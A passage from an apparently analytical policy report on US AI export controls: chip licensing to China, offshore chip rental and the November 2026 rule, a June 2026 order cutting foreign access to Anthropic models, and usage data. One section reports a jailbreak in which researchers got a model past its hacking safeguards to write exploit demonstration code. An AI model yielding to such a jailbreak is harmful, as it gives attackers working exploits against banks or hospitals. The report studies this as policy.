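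The licensing records show what might have happened without Beijing's restrictions. Commerce approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send to China, though some of the remaining applications may still be pending. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to that list only after Commerce had approved their licences.

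China received few H200s in 2026, but the US government was only partly responsible. The Commerce Department had permitted roughly ten times as many as Nvidia seems to have shipped.

### Would selling slow Huawei?

Officials such as Sriram Krishnan argue that selling American chips to China keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's CUDA software and takes revenue from Huawei. On this view, a total ban would be self-defeating because it would give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve.

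The best evidence for this is Beijing's effort to keep H200s out, which it would have no reason to do if the chips only helped China. The Chinese government evidently believes that purchases from Nvidia would hurt Chinese chipmakers, and it is well placed to judge. Nvidia's experience also gives the argument some support. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

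But the same behavior makes the strategy hard to carry out, because the United States cannot make Chinese developers dependent on its chips if their government decides how many they may have. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the market by August 2026. Beijing can admit enough H200s to relieve its labs' worst shortages while reserving the rest of the demand for Huawei.

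Huawei also cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Until it can, Nvidia's sales to China add to the country's computing power and take very little business from Huawei.

Opponents of chip sales to China point to its shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales improve China's ability to develop frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. In April 2026, after a classified briefing by the CIA and other agencies, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that export controls had strengthened America's advantage. Both men already favored tighter controls, and the public can't check what the agencies told them.

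Opponents of chip sales to China sometimes overstate what a weaker chip can do. Training a frontier model on H200s takes more chips, electricity and networking than training it on newer hardware, which is part of the administration's reason for allowing the sales. But China has electricity to spare, so the extra power use is less of a handicap there than in the United States.

For now, the case against selling chips to China is stronger. Good evidence supports its main claim, that China lacks chips, whereas selling would hurt Huawei only under conditions that don't yet hold.

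### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese developer could get better chips by renting them abroad than by buying what Washington would license. Until November 2026 the process worked like this:

1. The developer wants several thousand Blackwell chips. Commerce would refuse to let anyone ship them to China. Since November 2023 the exporter has also needed a licence to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.
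2. A data center company with no Chinese parent buys the chips and installs them in Malaysia, which requires no licence.
3. The developer rents the machines and sends its training data to them. Commerce had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.
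4. The developer trains its model and copies the finished weights to China. The chips never leave Malaysia, and nobody has broken the rules on exporting them.

ByteDance has legally used 36,000 Blackwell chips at one site in Malaysia. If they are B200s, they have about the same processing performance as 82,000 H200s, which is close to everything Nvidia seems to have sold to China in the third quarter.

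Some Chinese companies may have gone further and acquired Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries. Doing so already required a licence, but the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations. When the administration stopped enforcing the rule, some companies wondered whether the requirement still applied. Commerce issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that it did. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials then argued among themselves about whether they had left a loophole. In July, Representative Bill Huizenga complained to Kessler that the guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had already obtained. Kessler said that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

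Congress had also begun to address chip rental. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would give Commerce explicit authority over cloud access, but the Senate had not passed it by November.

### The November 2026 rule

The administration acted on its own that month, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. If they are right, the case shows how a legal rental business can hide smuggling, since a company with real data centers has a good reason to order thousands of chips.

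Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The new rule appeared on November 16. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau issued it. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19 while the bureau collects comments that may lead to changes.

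Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center abroad now needs a license if they know the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is far too few chips for a frontier training run, and the Malaysian site that ByteDance has used would exceed the threshold about a hundredfold.

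Linked data centers count together toward the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a customer can't easily avoid it by spreading its work over several sites. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue.

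The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if the chips will never serve a Chinese customer. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from only this part of the rule, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence but may still need one to rent them to a large Chinese customer.

The bureau formally removed Biden's Diffusion Rule from the regulations 18 months after promising to do so. The repeal ended the legal confusion about which provisions still applied and abolished the rule's special control on model weights.

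As written, the rule closes much of the gap. But it does not ban rental, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider applications case by case, without presuming refusal. It also exempts recommendation systems, the software that chooses products or videos for online shops and social media. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and a data center may struggle to prove that a customer uses its chips only to recommend videos, not to train a language model.

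The rule also controls chips that leave the United States, so it seems not to cover Chinese customers who rent from US data centers. Wiley notes that the government has narrowed but not abandoned its old position on the cloud.

The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. This is tougher on partners than Commerce was in July, when it loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates. The looser controls probably reflect the Emirates' security agreements with Washington, but they mean that an autocracy with a negotiated deal can now get chips more easily than Brazil, a democracy.

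### The meeting in Shenzhen

On November 19, the day the rule took effect and Mast released the licensing records, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. The meeting did not change chip policy. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), it produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

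The two governments promised more cooperation on AI, but China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington did not resolve the dispute over the new rule (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The two countries' trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), so the rule could still become part of a deal.

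In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which blocks most exports to listed firms, because the administration did not want to escalate tensions with Beijing. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides.

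Under the coalition-lead logic, a government would stop denying chips to its rival only in exchange for something that mattered more to the lead. The administration also uses denial as a bargaining tool in its trade relations with China. It has so far kept its firmest restriction, the ban on selling Blackwell chips, but it also blocked H20 sales in 2025 and allowed them again after three months.

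### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one index and tracks how long Chinese models take to match each new American high score. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. That May, Anthropic gave a consistent estimate of several months or more, although the company has an interest in tighter controls.

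Both figures are imprecise. A Chinese model can lead on one task, as Kimi K3 did in web programming in July 2026, while trailing on most others. Distillation may also improve a model's test scores more than its general ability. Public comparisons leave out the stronger models that American labs have not released, so the gap between the best systems is probably wider than these comparisons show.

The American lead is larger in computing power, but estimates depend on what is measured. Rhodium Group's ratio of ten to one for 2025 compares spending on data centers, which is a rough guide to computing power because the same capacity can cost different amounts in the two countries. Epoch AI counted known AI supercomputers in early 2025 and found about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. Its list covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and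 Chinese companies had become secretive about their machines.

A third method is to count the chips. The table starts from the 2025 estimates that the Institute for Progress cites, including about 11 million American chips, and adds different numbers of licensed American chips to the Chinese total.

| Chips available to China | Total | American chips for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production in 2025 | 0.2 to 0.8 million | 14 to 55 |
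| Plus about 90,000 H200s, roughly the third-quarter sales | 0.3 to 0.9 million | 12 to 38 |
| Plus all 879,868 approved chips | 1.1 to 1.7 million | 7 to 10 |
| Plus all 3.4 million chips that companies applied for | 3.6 to 4.2 million | About 3 |

These ratios are only illustrative. They combine production from 2025 with licences from 2026, treat all chips as equal, and count chips that American companies sold abroad as part of the American supply. They also leave out chips that China smuggled in or rented. Still, they suggest that the actual H200 sales made little difference to the lead, while selling the full licensed amount would more than double even the high estimate of Chinese supply.

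American policy therefore gets a mixed result on the lead test. It meets the test on Blackwell chips, which Washington still refuses to sell to China, and a rule against renting them, in place since November, could work if officials enforce it. It fails on the H200 because Washington approved enough of these chips to reduce the lead considerably, then in effect relied on Beijing to keep them out.

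### What licensing data leave out

A licence record shows what a company is allowed to ship, but a company can hold a licence for years without using it. The published records cover only about six months of approvals, and Mast, who chose to release them, is a leading critic of the sales.

Licensed sales figures don't include smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If that figure is about right, more chips entered China through smuggling in 2024 than through Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter of 2026.

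Rental is even harder to count, because until November nobody had to report it to the US government. The new rule should produce better data, since foreign data centers will have to identify their Chinese customers when they apply for licences. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the exemption for American companies in the five new licence countries also depends on monthly reports. But those records will go to the Commerce Department, and outsiders may have to wait for another committee chairman to publish them.

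## When Washington cut off foreign access to frontier models

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI applied in practice only to chips and chipmaking equipment. On June 12 the Commerce Department went further than Biden's unenforced control on model weights by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two new Anthropic models. For the next two weeks, no customer in the United States or abroad could use either model.

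This is the most direct evidence so far on the sharing test, which asks whether partners get the best technology when American customers do.

### From voluntary review to an order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organizations use the model to secure their own systems. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Trump's June 2 executive order to that announcement.

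The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump did not mention allies in the order, and he included a clause ruling out any reading of it as a mandatory licensing requirement.

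A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone.

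Officials worried about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

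### How an export control reached American users

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter can affect people who never leave the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to serve a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle as well as one in Toronto.

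The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, because an IP address shows only roughly where a user is. The order took effect immediately, and Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, the Miami Herald reported. The only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

Chip exporters rarely have this problem because they ship to a known buyer and address, while AI companies serve closed models to people of every nationality from the same servers. Unless AI companies start checking citizenship, another sudden order of this kind would probably cut off Americans too.

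Commerce's legal authority for the order is doubtful. The order departs from the department's old position that cloud access is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat a model, or access to one, as subject to the export rules. The Harvard essay compares Fable 5 with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Fable's users get less, because they never receive a copy of the model.

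Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model is enough for distillation, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But that would not explain the order's scope, because Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia and applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of Britain and Japan.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. If Commerce's view of the law is right, the department could issue a similar directive for almost any AI service sold over the internet.

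### Americans first

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored some access on June 26. His letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 organizations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

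On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 did not, because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

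| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5, US users | Fable 5, foreign users | Mythos 5, US organizations | Mythos 5, foreign organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Open | Open | Glasswing partners | Few, if any |
| June 12 to 26 | None | None | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | None | More than 100 on the approved list | None |
| From July 1 | Open | Open | Approved list, with more to follow | Under discussion; EU cybersecurity agency testing by September |

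The period after June 26 is stronger evidence of how Washington shares frontier models than the first two weeks. Commerce had aimed the original order at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too, so partners were no worse off than anyone else. Once officials could choose who got Mythos 5 back, they began with American organizations.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, also faced restrictions. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26 OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time.

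OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the limits a short-term step and argues that such a process should not "become the long-term default", partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners". By July 8 the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The delay was shorter than Fable's and no one lost a tool they were already using, but foreign governments had no more say in it than in Fable's.

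### What partners said, and what they could use meanwhile

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but called them a "shared challenge" and objected to measures that discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said Europe was an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

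Britain asked for an exemption, but Downing Street was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government could not use Fable 5 even though its AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch.

The United Arab Emirates was less critical. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to be "included in the process" so they could apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. He in effect offered to help enforce the controls in return for a say in them. This is close to the exchange in the coalition-lead logic, although the offer came from an autocracy.

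The reaction in France was the angriest. The conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", according to a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The commentary argues that the episode was a security problem in need of better governance, not a kill switch aimed at Europe. But it also objects that the order sorted people by nationality instead of by threat, so that it covered a French hospital's security team but not an American cybercriminal.

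Partners still had access to other advanced models. Anthropic's other models stayed available everywhere, including Claude Opus 4.8, until then its strongest general model. Regnier said that the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, while it negotiated over Mythos. For most businesses, the loss meant using the second-best model instead of the best. It mattered more to agencies that defend computer networks, because attackers need to find only one flaw that the defenders' weaker model has missed.

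Project Glasswing was supposed to help such agencies, but it was slow to reach foreign ones even without the order. Cameron Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, had already heard foreign diplomats complain that only American organizations could join at first. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be admitted. Anthropic also planned to add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only around September, without access to the newer version 5.1.

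Export controls can explain only the first weeks of that delay. The rest may be due to negotiations between Anthropic and the Commission and to continuing coordination with Washington, but neither side has published enough to show how much each factor contributed.

Competitors immediately used the cut-off to promote their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes two launches as responses to the American order. The Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and Japan's Sakana AI promoted its own model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls. No lab can train a frontier model overnight, so the order must have changed the advertising more than the products. Still, it gave a lab in an allied country a new sales argument.

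Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the episode with 2013, when he was running the Commerce Department and Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Obama reassured the public that the program in question did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European courts later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. But European customers kept buying American cloud services on a large scale, so the comparison better supports a prediction of lasting distrust than one of lost sales.

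Washington's conduct is mixed on the sharing test. It passes for Fable 5 before June 12 and again from July 1, when foreigners could use the model on the same day as Americans, but fails for Mythos 5, because American organizations got it back first and the main European agency later received an older version. Partners also lost access without notice, and the administration made no exception even for an ally that had tested the product.

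### Did the export strategy still matter?

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, concluded from the order that the export strategy had become irrelevant to decision makers. White House spokesperson Kush Desai told Axios that the administration was trying to "balance" innovation and national security. Lobbyist Joseph Hoefer suggested that the case might be a one-off that the administration would settle.

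Ball's judgment fits the June 12 decision quite well. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department was recruiting allies to Pax Silica that same month, but had no formal opportunity to point out how the order would affect them.

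However, Ball's statement goes too far as a judgment on the whole administration. In November the same Commerce Department designated the first export packages and agreed to chip sales to Qatar. A better explanation is that the export strategy mattered to the officials responsible for exports, but the officials responsible for controls did not have to consult them. That would also explain why Desai's "balance" is hard to find in the order itself, which contained no exemption for allies, no notice period and no gradual withdrawal. The balancing came afterwards, during two and a half weeks of negotiation.

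As far as is publicly known, Washington has used export controls to recall a model only once, in the Anthropic case. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the later limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence that Anthropic was not singled out. A second company did soon have to wait for the government, but officials asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, and they did so before anyone depended on the model.

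The threat of another recall also remains. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. That makes the framework less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, calls it voluntary "in name only".

Later developments give partners little to rely on:

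- In July CNBC reported on "Gold Eagle", a new government clearinghouse that would decide which companies and organizations get early access to the most powerful models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told Quartz that these decisions "rest entirely with the companies".
- In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.
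- In November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on renting chips without mentioning access to models, and the rule itself ended the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

The United States therefore has no published rule on when foreigners may use a frontier model, and by early December it seems to have given allies no public assurance in place of one. Buyers would have less reason to build alternatives if Washington limited its power to cut them off, but in June Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

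### A lead spent on safety, or an ad hoc veto?

The order can be read as an early case of a leading country using some of its lead for safety, with officials for once putting caution ahead of speed. The danger they feared was real, since a model of this class without working safeguards could help attackers break into banks or hospitals. They also had to decide quickly, and a mistaken withdrawal, unlike an attack, can be reversed. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

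The delay also produced some safety work. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. OpenAI used its preview period for further testing. If Chinese labs trail by seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal equal only about 8% of the US lead.

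But that figure makes the order look more effective than it was, because it measures a delay in sales, while Amodei's buffer depends on slower development. Nothing stopped Anthropic from training its next model in June. The order probably slowed some research by keeping foreign employees away from the company's best models for two weeks. It named only Anthropic, and it did not cover citizens or permanent residents, who include many foreign-born engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate its effect when they infer from the share of technical staff who are foreign-born (up to 70%) that it locked out most of the engineers at American labs.

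On the other reading, the order was an ad hoc veto. Officials had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Anthropic's tests suggest that the order also prevented very little. Every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. Kessler said that the government had made its own assessment, but the government has not published one that contradicts the company's.

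The Defense Department had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the view that the order was meant more to hurt a disfavored company than to regulate frontier models. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this view, because OpenAI had no such dispute. The government's choice to order Anthropic but only ask OpenAI is evidence for it, though Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI had not.

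The second reading better explains the June 12 order, because the order's nationality rule did not match the threat and its legal grounds did not match its scope. The GPT-5.6 delay is easier to defend as a safety measure, because it came before the launch and ended within two weeks. Neither action was part of a plan for using the lead. Together they earn at most a partial pass on the use test. Officials showed that they will delay a frontier model over a safety concern, but they have not set aside time for safety in advance or said what would justify the next delay.

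Anthropic's position is somewhat awkward because it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. It asks for that power to rest on a statute and a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A coalition would also need a role for the allies who lose access. Britain's institute already tests American models, so Washington could consider its findings in such a decision without much delay.

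### How much one case can show

The episode shows that Commerce can end foreign access to a frontier model in one evening, without warning and without the State Department's agreement. One recall in a summer is too little evidence to estimate how often this will happen, and several of the circumstances were unusual. The framework for reviewing models was ten days old and unfinished, the hacking abilities were new, and the company was already in conflict with the government. Some of these circumstances won't recur, but models with dangerous abilities will keep appearing, probably more often.

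Later cases may also be harder to detect. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and this one became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text. If officials had quietly asked a company to delay a launch in Europe, outsiders might have assumed the delay was a commercial decision. A foreign ministry considering a ten-year contract therefore has to guess the risk of another cut-off. It has only one well-documented case to judge from and isn't allowed to read the framework.

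## Usage data and surveys: what the world runs and whom it trusts

The June cut-off gave foreign buyers a reason to worry about relying on American AI, but customers often keep buying from suppliers they worry about. The best recent figures suggest American companies dominate chips and cloud computing, while Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly.

| Layer | What the figure counts | American | Chinese |
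|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips supplied in 2025 | About 11 million | 0.2 to 0.8 million |
| Cloud computing | World spending, third quarter of 2025 | 62% for the three largest companies | No company in the top three |
| Chatbots | DeepSeek's share of use, second half of 2025 | No figure | 89% in China, 43% in Russia, low in Europe |
| Open-weight models | Downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion |
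| Models used through a routing service | Tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, top nine models only | 19 trillion | 111 trillion |

### Chips and cloud computing

The chip estimates that the Institute for Progress cites put American companies' share of the two countries' combined supply at 93% to 98%. They include chips that stayed in the United States, so they don't show what other countries run. A closer measure of that is the American share of investment in AI data centers abroad, which the institute puts at more than half.

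The cloud figure comes from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, which put Amazon at 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. It covers ordinary storage and databases as well as AI, and it excludes banks and ministries that run their own servers. It also doesn't show which models customers use, since a customer can run a Chinese model on an American cloud.

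### Chatbots by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%, followed by Singapore with 60.9%. The United States came 24th with 28.3%, and the world average was 16.3%. By March 2026 the Emirates had reached 70.1%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

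Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymized data from its own products, which it adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people own a Windows computer. They also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

Microsoft also maps DeepSeek's market share by country. Outside China, it was highest in Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). In these countries, American services face restrictions or people have little access to foreign technology, so the shares are weak evidence of what people would choose if every service were available.

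Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times the level in other regions. Its chatbot is free, so users don't need a credit card, and Huawei has helped to promote it. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* adds that DeepSeek is often the default chatbot on Chinese phones. Press accounts differ on DeepSeek's exact share. A story carried by LexisNexis (2026) gives 11% to 14% for a group of countries that includes Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, while *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gives 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe.

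DeepSeek has a head start in much of Africa, but even by the higher figures its market there is small, because most potential customers do not use generative AI yet. In Nigeria, 10.1% of working-age people used it in early 2026, according to iAfrica. If DeepSeek had an 18% share in a country with that level of use, its users would be less than 2% of working-age people.

These shares also miss most uses of DeepSeek's open weights. If a Kenyan company builds a DeepSeek model into its own app, the app's users don't show up as DeepSeek users, and they may not know whose model they are talking to.

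### Downloads of open-weight models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best count of downloads. It covers about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 56% of the total, against 35% for American models and 8% for European ones. About 70% of the adaptations uploaded in February 2026 were based on Chinese models.

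Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Much of its lead comes from small models, which people and automated programs download frequently. Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with what is typical for its size and age. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times that benchmark, while DeepSeek's V3.2 fell well short of it.

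Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated software test may download the same small model thousands of times without anyone reading its output, while a bank can download a large model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Hugging Face's counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand argue that the overall trend is sound because other measures of use show the same pattern.

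Another limit is that their regional figures sort models by where the developer is headquartered, not where the downloader lives, so some of the 1.15 billion downloads are by Chinese developers using Chinese models.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 research papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models as research tools or studied them. Among papers that relied on a single model family, OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while Qwen rose to 22.0%. But Chinese open-weight models were used much more often in papers with authors at Chinese institutions (an estimated 37.1% in 2026) than in papers with no visible link to China (9.2%), after adjusting for other differences between the papers.

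Researchers outside China make real use of Chinese models, but much less than the worldwide totals suggest. Scientists are not typical users, and many need open weights so that others can repeat their work.

### Use through a routing service

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models. It processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 53% of all tokens. The other three were American and handled 9%. Less popular models handled the remaining 38%, so both countries' total shares are probably higher.

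Ranking models by spending can reverse the order. Chen (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reports that OpenRouter users spend more on software implementation than on any other type of task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, more than twice the share of the next model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chen wrote for a Chinese state outlet, which had no obvious reason to favor an American company.

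Token counts also favor cheap models because AI agents send most of the tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that agents sent 79% of tokens by November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times during one task, so a developer who leaves a few agents running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting.

OpenRouter's customers are not representative of AI users worldwide either. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presented a 2025 analysis of OpenRouter's traffic as a measure of global usage. The Chinese share had indeed grown from only 1.2% in late 2024, but the analysis covered just that one platform.

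Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* shows how small OpenRouter was. When OpenRouter was processing about 3 trillion tokens a day, China was using about 140 trillion, nearly all of them outside OpenRouter. OpenAI had handled about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025, and Google about 14 trillion a day through its own interface late that year. A company with a direct contract with OpenAI or Google doesn't need a router, so OpenRouter probably attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily. Those developers should be the first to switch to cheap Chinese models.

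### The same country by four measures

Suppose a country has four users of AI. All the figures in this table are invented.

| User | AI chips in the country | Model | Downloads a year | Tokens a day (billions) | Paid to model developers ($ millions a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 100 from Nvidia | Small Qwen models, which automated tests keep fetching | 9,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Bank | 850 from Nvidia | A large DeepSeek model, stored on the bank's own servers | 1 | 39 | 0 |
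| Start-up | 50 from Nvidia | Google's open-weight Gemma | 999 | 5 | 0 |
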